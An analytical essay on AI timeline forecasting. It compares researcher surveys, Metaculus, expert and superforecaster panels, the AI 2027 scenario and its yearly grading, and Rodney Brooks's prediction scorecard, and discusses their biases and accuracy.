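Most researchers invited to take these surveys do not respond. AI Impacts had a response rate of 15% in 2023. In 2024 it sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, about 10%, then removed people it had invited by mistake. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace cites a review of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but a rate of about 10% could be expected when more than 20,000 people were invited.

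A low response rate biases a survey little if the people who reply think much like those who don't. To avoid hearing only from enthusiasts, AI Impacts paid respondents and described the subject in its 2023 invitation only as "the future of AI progress". It also compared the backgrounds of people who replied and people who didn't. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average researcher, and they expected HLMI earlier than others did, so the survey's forecast date would probably have been slightly earlier if everyone had replied.

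In Grace's strongest check for bias, respondents who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median chance of human extinction or a similar disaster, 5%, as everyone else. This is good evidence that worried people didn't produce that figure by answering in large numbers, but it doesn't show that the forecast dates are equally free of bias.

The 2024 survey probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts uses to find participants. Their staff know more about unreleased systems than other researchers, but they also have more reason to believe in the technology because their employers sell it. Including more of them would probably make the survey's forecast date earlier, but not necessarily more accurate.

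Comparing surveys from different years can also hide changes in individual respondents' views. Zhang and colleagues matched the answers of 49 people who took part in both 2016 and 2019. Their combined forecast moved from 2062 to 2076, while the forecasts from the two full surveys barely differed. With so few people, the change could easily be due to chance.

### Every task by 2047, every occupation by 2116

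In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked one random group of respondents about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and another about "full automation of labour". Both terms meant that unaided machines could do the work better and more cheaply than people, but HLMI applied to tasks and full automation to occupations.

| Target in the 2023 survey | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task (HLMI) | 2027 | 2047 |
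| Machines can do every occupation | 2037 | 2116 |

These answers are inconsistent. Since occupations are made up of tasks, full automation should arrive no later than HLMI. Yet the forecast wait was 93 years for full automation and 24 for HLMI.

Sarma and colleagues say that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. That would explain a delay between the two, but AI Impacts told respondents to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether employers would adopt it. Some respondents may have ignored the instruction, since "full automation of labour" sounds like it describes society.

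The order of the questions may also have contributed. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and named one they expected to be among the last automated. Someone who has just pictured a difficult job will probably give a later date than someone who has thought only about "every task". If so, the HLMI date may be too early because respondents overlook the hardest tasks, or the date for all occupations may be too late because they concentrate on them.

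The researchers who ran the survey were also puzzled. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi asks whether respondents really expect machines to do AI research better and more cheaply than people for two human generations while the world stays more or less normal. Probably very few do. The two questions went to different, randomly assigned groups, so no respondent necessarily holds both views, but the groups should have had similar beliefs.

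The gap between the forecast dates for human-level machines and for full automation narrowed from 104 years in 2022 to 69 in 2023 and 56 in December 2024, when the date for full automation was 2098. Both dates moved earlier each time, so the surveys are better evidence that researchers' timelines have shortened than of when researchers expect human-level machines. The largest change came between 2022 and 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Grace says the forecasts should be "treated as rough estimates".

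### Metaculus and the institute's panel

Metaculus users can revise their forecasts at any time, so their dates are more current than a survey's. The site has two long-running questions about general AI, and each defines it by a list of tests that a single system must pass.

Kurzweil cited the easier question, about "weakly general AI", in support of his forecast. In July 2026, the forecast date for that question was August 2028.

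The stricter question requires a machine to pass a two-hour Turing test against judges who try to expose it, score highly in a wide range of academic subjects and in programming, and assemble a model car from its instructions. According to Sarma and colleagues, Metaculus dates fell from about 50 years away to about five years away as of 2025, even on questions that require robotics. But by July 2026 the date for the stricter question had moved roughly two years later, to October 2032, while AI systems were improving quickly.

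The tests may partly explain this delay. Many systems can pass the exams, but nobody can settle the question until a single system has also built the car and faced the judges. So a user who thinks human-level AI has arrived should still name a later date if he expects the robotics to take time or nobody to organise the full set of tests. The Metaculus date is ten years earlier than the 2042 survey date, but Metaculus asks only about passing four tests, which is much easier than the survey's standard of doing every task.

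The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, and puts many of the same questions to superforecasters. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute reported median AGI dates of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. AGI here means a system better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

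The dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by then that AGI existed. An expert who gives 80%, and thinks AGI is equally likely to come before or after 2050 if it comes this century, gives only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 and reaches 50% at a later date. News reports that say experts give even odds of AGI by 2050 therefore make the panel seem to expect AGI sooner than it does.

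### What happened to the near-term forecasts

The best-documented test of these groups is the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters debated their forecasts for months. In 2025 the institute checked the questions that had resolved. Four concerned AI, and the table gives the chance that each group had assigned to what happened:

| Result by mid-2025 | Experts | Superforecasters |
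|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long passages of text | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were less accurate on every one of these questions. Treated as a single forecast, their figure for the Olympiad question has a Brier score of 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible. Over all the resolved questions, including those on other subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate. They also overestimated how fast some climate technologies would improve, so they weren't sceptical about technology in general.

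Four questions about overlapping abilities are a small sample, but later forecasts missed in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared the panel's forecasts with results up to September 2026. He had joined the panel in August 2025, so his own forecasts are among those he scored:

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
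| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person takes | Most forecasters: three hours by the end of 2026 | Three hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

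Todd's forecasts for the first two were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster did worse. The FrontierMath comparison is only approximate, because the benchmark's makers corrected many faulty problems in June 2026. The corrections can't explain the whole difference, since the score had already passed Todd's forecast six months earlier.

Todd may have picked cases that favour fast progress, since he chose which results to discuss and had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. However, the institute similarly concluded in its own 2026 comparison that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Todd also reports that most of the cautious forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now.

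Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he assumed a rate between the old one and the new one. He also extrapolated scores linearly. A score that starts at 2% and doubles every six months reaches 64% in two and a half years, but a forecaster who sees the first rise and keeps adding two points expects 12%. Todd says that by the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes and his forecasts had improved.

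He thinks the heads of AI companies did better than most and were only slightly too optimistic. He estimates that what they said would happen in six months took six to 18. That error is small for a short forecast, but a wait of 18 months is three times as long as predicted, and the same factor would turn a three-year forecast of AGI into a nine-year one.

### Milestones in the researchers' surveys

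AI Impacts also asks researchers when machines will reach particular milestones. In the 2016 survey, respondents expected AI to write a good high-school essay in 2026, and ChatGPT could do so by the end of 2022. In the 2022 survey, they expected AI to write simple Python programs in about 2027, but GPT-4 was already writing them well in 2023. When AI Impacts repeated the question in October 2023, the median forecast was still about two years away. Some respondents seem not to have known what existing systems could do.

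Researchers do change their forecasts in response to such surprises. According to the survey, as quoted by IFLScience, respondents in 2023 gave earlier dates than those in 2022 for 21 of 32 shorter-term milestones.

The most striking error concerns mathematics. In 2023 researchers expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize, according to VentureBeat. Todd reports that the median forecast in December 2024 was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved one of the seven, about the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids, though experts could take years to confirm it. The Riemann hypothesis is another, and if the November proof of it counts as AI's work, the 2054 forecast was 28 years too late. A strict reader might not count the proof, because Alpöge steered Claude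 for months.

Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict it, in July 2025. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

The 2054 date was also hard to reconcile with the rest of the survey, whose respondents gave an even chance of machines doing *every* task better than people by 2042. Hardly any mathematician has solved a Millennium problem, so a machine could be better than all of them and still not solve one. But it would be surprising if machines that did mathematics better and more cheaply than people needed another 12 years to do it.

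Researchers were also too optimistic about some milestones. In 2016 the median respondent expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothes-shop employee by about 2022, and to assemble any Lego set from its instructions by about the end of 2024. Robots could do neither by those dates. Counting only the milestones that came early would therefore exaggerate researchers' pessimism, especially about physical work.

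### Do these errors carry over to human-level machines?

Forecasters who underestimate how fast AI is improving may also predict human-level machines too late. The argument is strongest when the date depends on the same abilities that the tests measure. In mathematics, at least, forecasters who underestimated progress on the FrontierMath benchmark also underestimated progress in original research. Todd had doubted that success on FrontierMath, where the answers are already known, would lead to original results, but AI systems solved hundreds of open problems soon after mastering it.

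HLMI is different because it requires machines to do every task, so its date depends on the slowest one. Suppose a researcher expects machines to match the best mathematicians in 2054 and the best plumbers in 2060. Her date for HLMI can be no earlier than 2060. When machines match the best mathematicians in 2026 instead, her mathematics forecast is off by 28 years, but she has no direct reason to change the 2060 date. The robots that arrived later than the 2016 survey predicted suggest that researchers could have underestimated the difficulty of the slowest tasks.

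She should change it if she expects machines that are good at mathematics and programming to speed up research on robots. In that case her earlier error matters a great deal, because research has begun to speed up sooner than she expected. Her decision therefore depends largely on whether she believes in some version of an intelligence explosion, and a benchmark score is not enough evidence to decide that.

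The institute's definition of AGI leaves out physical occupations, so errors about mathematics and programming are more relevant to it. But those errors don't show which forecasters to trust. In 2022 the superforecasters were less accurate than the experts about AI, yet in 2026 they gave the earlier date for AGI. But in a 2026 study by the economist Ezra Karger and colleagues, covered in *How fast is AI going to develop?*, superforecasters expected slower progress to 2030 than AI experts did. In the tournament, people's accuracy on the resolved questions was also little related to how large they thought the long-term risks were.

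Subtracting the size of past errors from today's dates would be a mistake, because forecasters may already have corrected for them. A good forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of her next revision, because if she could, she would revise her forecast now. Researchers' dates for HLMI moved earlier in both surveys after 2022, which might mean that researchers react too slowly to surprises. But their dates hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, and the Metaculus dates have recently moved later.

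The panel's experts gave 2050 as their date in April and May 2026, after many of the surprises in mathematics and programming. They may still be underestimating AI, or they may think the remaining parts of professional work are much harder to automate. Forecasts about ordinary work would help show which explanation is right. According to Portfolio, the panel's experts expect generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public expects 10%.

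## AI 2027 and Rodney Brooks's scorecard: forecasts graded year by year

Most of the forecasters described so far named a date and left other people to check it. Two recent forecasts include dated intermediate steps, and their authors grade them in public. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, follows a fictional AI company until its machines surpass people at everything. In 2018, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who taught at MIT, published a list of technologies that he thought would take longer than most people expected, and promised to grade his predictions every year until 2050.

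### The scenario

The lead author of AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. His co-authors include Eli Lifland, who ranks first on a RAND forecasting leaderboard, and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more readable. They call their company OpenBrain and give a figure for how much AI speeds up its research:

| Date in the scenario | What happens | Speed of research on algorithms |
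|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | AI agents order food and edit spreadsheets, unreliably | Not given |
| Early 2026 | AI automates much routine coding | 1.5 times normal |
| Mid-2026 | China begins to nationalise its AI research | Not given |
| January 2027 | AI nearly matches the best human research engineers | 3 times |
| March 2027 | AI becomes a "superhuman coder" | 4 times |
| End of 2027 | AI surpasses people at every task | Far higher |

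A speed of 3 means OpenBrain learns as much about algorithms in one week as it would in three weeks without AI. Better algorithms account for only about half of AI progress, and the rest comes from more computing power.

Kokotajlo drew the later steps on a whiteboard for the columnist who wrote The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). With the scenario's numbers added, they are:

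1. In early 2027, AI can do any coding task as well as the best engineer at an AI company, but much faster and more cheaply.
2. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which do the work of 50,000 top coders at 30 times human speed. That equals 1.5 million people, but research only quadruples in speed, because experiments still take time and extra coders add less and less.
3. The copies build exercises that train AI to judge which experiments are worth running. By mid-2027, AI is better than any human AI researcher.
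4. That AI designs still better AI researchers, and superintelligence follows within months.

AI 2027 adds dates to Good's intelligence explosion. The third step is the hardest to defend, since a researcher may wait months to learn whether an experiment was a good choice, which leaves little data to train on. Lifland told the Lawfare podcast that the link between coding and faster research was a hypothesis. AI 2027 also says the events of 2027 could plausibly happen five times faster or slower, so a year in the story could take ten weeks or five years.

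### The year in the title

AI 2027 takes its date from its authors' most likely single year, not their median. The two can be far apart. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, every other single year less, and all later years a combined 70%, her most likely year is 2027 but her median is later.

According to AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), the scenario's timeline matched Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. By publication, his median for AGI had moved to 2028. He also saw a roughly 50% chance that 2027 would end without a superhuman coder, according to *AI 2027 vs. Reality*. Lifland expected one later, with a median of 2030, although the team's model gave December 2028.

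Readers could easily miss all this, and in November 2025 the AI 2027 team added a note to its website explaining that it didn't know when AGI would arrive. Two months later, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that news articles had misunderstood their revisions, which had been gradual. The complaint is fair, although the year in the title *AI 2027* probably contributed to the misunderstanding.

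### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Many readers took *AI 2027* seriously because of "What 2026 Looks Like", a blog post that Kokotajlo had published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. In it he described the next five years of AI year by year. He correctly predicted that models would reason step by step in writing, that companies would get better answers by spending more computing power on each question, that a single training run would cost $100 million, and that the United States would restrict exports of AI chips.

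Alexander graded Kokotajlo's post in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* and found it remarkably accurate, with some errors of timing. Kokotajlo had expected the chip controls in 2024 and an AI that could play the negotiation game Diplomacy at a human level in 2025. The controls came in late 2022, and an AI reached that level the same year. He also expected AI propaganda to matter more than it has.

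The post is one of the better records in AI forecasting, but Alexander was Kokotajlo's co-author when he graded it, and nobody compared its predictions with what other well-informed people expected in 2021. Kurzweil's scores were hard to interpret because they lacked the same comparison.

### How fast is reality moving?

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that progress on measurable quantities ran at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most other predictions were on schedule.

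| Measure | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion by the end of 2025 | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | Three to nine months | Two months at most |

The relative pace of a step is the time the scenario allowed for it divided by the time it took. In AI 2027, the leading company reaches a valuation of $500 billion about two months after the scenario's publication. OpenAI took about six months, so its relative pace on this measure was 2 ÷ 6, or 33%.

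The overall figure depends on how the measures are combined. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of them concerned computing power, so the authors averaged the categories instead and got a lower score.

One of the lowest scores was 17%, for how much AI speeds up software research. In a comment on Second Thoughts, an author explained that this came mostly from a revised estimate of the starting point. AI 2027 was written before the research organisation METR published its experiment in which programmers worked more slowly with early-2025 AI tools. AI Futures Project acknowledged that its starting estimate had been too high, so the 17% partly reflects an error in measuring AI's effect at the time rather than in predicting later progress.

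In July 2026 the team added a note that the pace was "more like 75%", and in August it gave a range of 70% to 90%. Part of the change may come from the grading, because the August assessment dropped some older predictions, including the coding test on which progress had fallen far behind the forecast. The team also judged the chapter in which China nationalises its AI research to be wrong so far. The team's largest numerical error was its prediction of how prominent AI would be in a public opinion survey.

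AI Futures Project turns the pace into a date by stretching the calendar. The scenario begins in April 2025, or 2025.25, and reaches almost complete automation of coding at the start of 2027. At 75% of the pace, the date becomes:

2025.25 + (2027 − 2025.25) ÷ 0.75 = 2027.58

That is about the end of July 2027. At 60% of the pace, it would be early 2028.

The calculation assumes that progress will keep lagging the scenario by the same proportion. This is doubtful because AI 2027 mostly extends existing trends for 2025 and 2026, then predicts that AI will make AI research accelerate sharply in 2027. That acceleration is its distinctive claim, and almost none of the predictions its authors have graded so far test it.

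### Criticism of the model

The most detailed attack on the forecast came in June 2025 from a physicist who blogs as titotal. The team had estimated the superhuman coder's arrival partly from METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled person takes. The horizon had recently been doubling about every four months. In one version of the model, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, so the waiting times add up like this:

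4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 months

On AI 2027's curve, the length of task AI can complete becomes infinite after 40 months, whether it starts at one hour or one second. As a teenager, Yudkowsky used the same kind of sum to calculate the singularity. Titotal objected that the curve fitted past data poorly and that the AI 2027 team had shared a graph that did not come from its own model.

AI 2027 justified the curve by arguing that someone who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year one, so the horizon could grow faster as tasks get longer. This supports some acceleration but not the figure of 10%. The authors accepted several of the criticisms, moved the model's median back by a year and a half in July 2025, and corrected the graph that December. The correction also affects the grading, because METR's later results are at 104% of the pace of a typical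 curve from the actual model but only 66% of the pace of the faulty curve.

Lifland had already suspected that the model contained unknown mistakes, so his own date was later than the model's. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate than December 2028.

By August 2026 the team had largely moved away from time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that nobody knows what horizon would correspond to automated coding, or whether any finite one would. They gave most weight to a different quantity, how many times faster engineers at AI companies can write code with AI's help. In their simplest version, this speed-up minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a speed-up of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20 when coding is automated:

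(20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1) = 19, or about 4.25 doublings

At five months each, that takes 21 months and gives May 2028. The starting value is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff reported an average speed-up of 4 in an April 2026 survey, but METR measured between 1.04 and 1.2, figures it thinks are too low. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 delays the date by a year.

A reader of the update raised a more basic problem. The team defines automated coding as the point at which a company would rather lose all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. But if AI did 95% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, coding would already be 20 times faster (1 ÷ 0.05), and the company would still need its engineers if AI couldn't do the last 5%. The fuller model assumes that AI will eventually learn every coding task, which is the point in dispute.

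*My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) simply makes the opposite forecast, that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary will have happened and AI will still not be improving itself in any meaningful way. This wording leaves plenty of room for argument, and graders will need something more precise.

### The dates since then

The team's forecasts have moved in both directions. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for automated coding was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved them to mid-2028 and mid-2030, mainly because AI had improved at long coding tasks faster than expected. The August update moved them slightly earlier. In October, Kokotajlo gave about a 50% chance of superintelligence by 2029, according to Sözcü's *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's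 panel expected AGI, a lower standard than superintelligence, in 2050.

The team shortened its forecasts again in November after a METR report from inside Anthropic. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi agrees with the direction of the change but disagrees with the team about 2027. He puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research that year at somewhat under 50%, which implies that the team now puts it at 50% or higher. He also thinks some people are overreacting to evidence they should have taken into account months earlier.

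Other evidence published that month points the opposite way. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam used data on how staff at OpenAI and Google work with AI, and found that the tasks AI could complete reliably were much shorter than in the scenario. At OpenAI, the gap had widened between June and October. Tests such as METR's need tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messier. This is a strong objection to reading the time horizon literally. But Naam had little data from Anthropic, whose work prompted the earlier dates, so the two sides may partly be describing different companies.

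### Brooks's list

Brooks had 42 years of experience in AI and robotics when he wrote his predictions, and a company he co-founded has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes. Most of his predictions take the form "no earlier than" a given year. The table gives some of them, with results to mid-2026:

| Prediction from January 2018 | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Not before 2028 | Waymo, the market leader, expected to reach ten cities in 2026 |
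| Driverless taxis that stop anywhere in an area | Not before 2032 | Disputed |
| Electric cars make up 30% of US car sales | Not before 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |
| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 to 2027 | Brooks counts language models |
| A robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks | Not before 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one |
| A robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog | Not before 2048 | Open |

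Brooks (2026) concluded in his eighth annual review, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, that he had done pretty well and had been slightly too optimistic overall. Los Angeles Times columnist Michael Hiltzik (2026) wrote in *A leading technologist deflates hype over robots* that the public should be grateful to Brooks.

The format makes Brooks's record look better than it is, though, because a "not before" prediction fails only if the event comes early. It stays correct if the event never happens. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) wrote in July 2026 that his dates for people on Mars now looked "wildly optimistic", but that he still expected to mark them as not wrong. Predictions with deadlines have the opposite bias, because they fail only if the event comes late or never happens. Giving both an earliest and a latest date would expose a forecaster to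 both kinds of error, but Brooks did this for only a few items.

Driverless taxis are the clearest case of a technology arriving earlier than Brooks predicted. Waymo already sells rides in cars with nobody at the wheel, years before his forecast date of 2032. Brooks labels such cases "hemming and hawing", because remote staff can advise the cars and gig workers close doors that passengers leave open. He has good evidence that this help matters. During a San Francisco power cut in December 2025, Waymo's cars met more than 7,000 dark traffic lights and often asked a person to confirm what to do. The requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked junctions.

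Even so, most people would say that a taxi without a driver is driverless. Brooks counts Waymo's cars as driverless when he grades his prediction about 50 cities, which is holding up so far. He should therefore also count them as evidence against his 2032 date.

Brooks is also generous to himself about language models. He predicted that something "beyond deep learning" would emerge, and admits that he didn't know what it would be. But deep learning means training neural networks with many layers, and his own review explains that language models are such networks with more layers. He was right that AI would have a new success at about that time. He deserves more credit for recognizing that he knew nothing about Bitcoin and leaving out a prediction that it would fall to $200.

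### Seven mistakes

A few months before publishing the list, Brooks had described seven common errors in an essay called "The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI":

- People overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate it in the long run.
- They imagine a future technology so advanced that it has no limits, which makes claims about it impossible to refute.
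- They see a machine do one thing well and assume it has the general ability of a person who can do that thing.
- They use words such as "learn" for machines as if they meant what they mean for people.
- They extend exponential growth without asking when it will stop. The iPod's memory doubled almost yearly to 160 gigabytes in 2007, a trend that would have given it 160,000 gigabytes by 2017.
- They imagine one invention arriving in a world that has otherwise stayed the same.
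- They expect people to adopt new technology much faster than they do, especially when it involves hardware.

The last of these has helped him most, since his most secure predictions are about cars and robots. The third is a less reliable guide to language models, which turned out to do many things their makers had not trained them for separately.

Brooks's record is little help in judging *AI 2027*, because the two forecasts barely overlap. He made no dated prediction in 2018 about programming or mathematics, where AI has improved fastest. In January 2026 he praised coding assistants for "real progress" but called the field narrow. Kokotajlo's argument can start from progress in that field alone, if skill at coding leads to skill at research.

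Brooks and Kokotajlo disagree about the next decade. Brooks predicts that the dexterity of robots in practical use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands through 2036. If superintelligence arrived by 2029 and could do research as fast as Kokotajlo expects, it would have seven years to improve robot hands.

### Who read it, and what changed

*AI 2027 vs. Reality* reports nearly a million visits to the scenario's website. In a May 2025 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, Vice President JD Vance said he had read the scenario. Yoshua Bengio, the neural network pioneer, recommended it in a statement posted on the site. Sarma and colleagues thank Kokotajlo for comments on their RAND review.

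None of this shows that anyone acted differently. When asked in that interview whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know and worried that China would carry on. That argument was already common in Washington, and the scenario, which includes stolen AI models and a race between two countries, could have strengthened it as easily as the case for slowing down. There is clearer evidence of the Singularity Institute's influence, since DeepMind's founders used its Summit to meet an investor.

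There is better evidence that AI laboratories influenced the forecasters. AI 2027 opens by citing predictions by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that AGI would arrive within five years. The team moved its dates earlier in April 2026 partly because company researchers it respected still expected automated research soon. An investor who treats the companies' predictions and the team's forecast as independent opinions is therefore counting some of the same evidence twice.

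Sarma and colleagues claim more broadly that models of computing growth and of rapid AI progress "increasingly shape expectations and investment". Like Moore's law, a forecast of early AGI can be partly self-fulfilling. It may also lead a government to fund a national project or restrict AI, which could hasten or delay AGI. Sarma and colleagues recommend that institutions independent of the AI companies test these models as thoroughly as climate models are tested.

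Forecasts could plausibly have these effects, but the effects are hard to show. AI companies were already raising enormous sums before *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, so later growth in spending can't be credited to it. Showing an effect would require a decision that changed after the decision-maker read the forecast, and a good reason to think it would not have changed otherwise. Jonas Vollmer, who contributed to the scenario, works for a fund that invested early in Anthropic, and Alexander describes this as a practical kind of AI forecasting. The fund's investment is an example of people with a view about AI's future moving money, but it isn't evidence that *AI 2027* influenced investment.

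Sarma and colleagues also count investment as evidence about when AGI will arrive, because investors have money at stake. This conflicts somewhat with their warning, since if forecasts attract investment, investment partly reflects the forecasts and cannot fully confirm them.

A forecast's influence also makes it harder to grade. Kokotajlo's 2021 post had too few readers to have caused the chip controls or the $100 million training runs, so its successes count as foresight. If coding is automated in 2027, sceptics will be able to ask whether companies hurried because they expected it. Warnings have the opposite problem, because they look mistaken when people heed them and prevent what they predicted.

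The team now wants its forecast not to come true. In 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal for governments to delay superintelligence until about 2040. In August it clarified that its dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so a successful slowdown would not count as a forecasting error. But if governments do slow AI down, the dates will be impossible to grade, because nobody will be able to observe how fast it would otherwise have developed.
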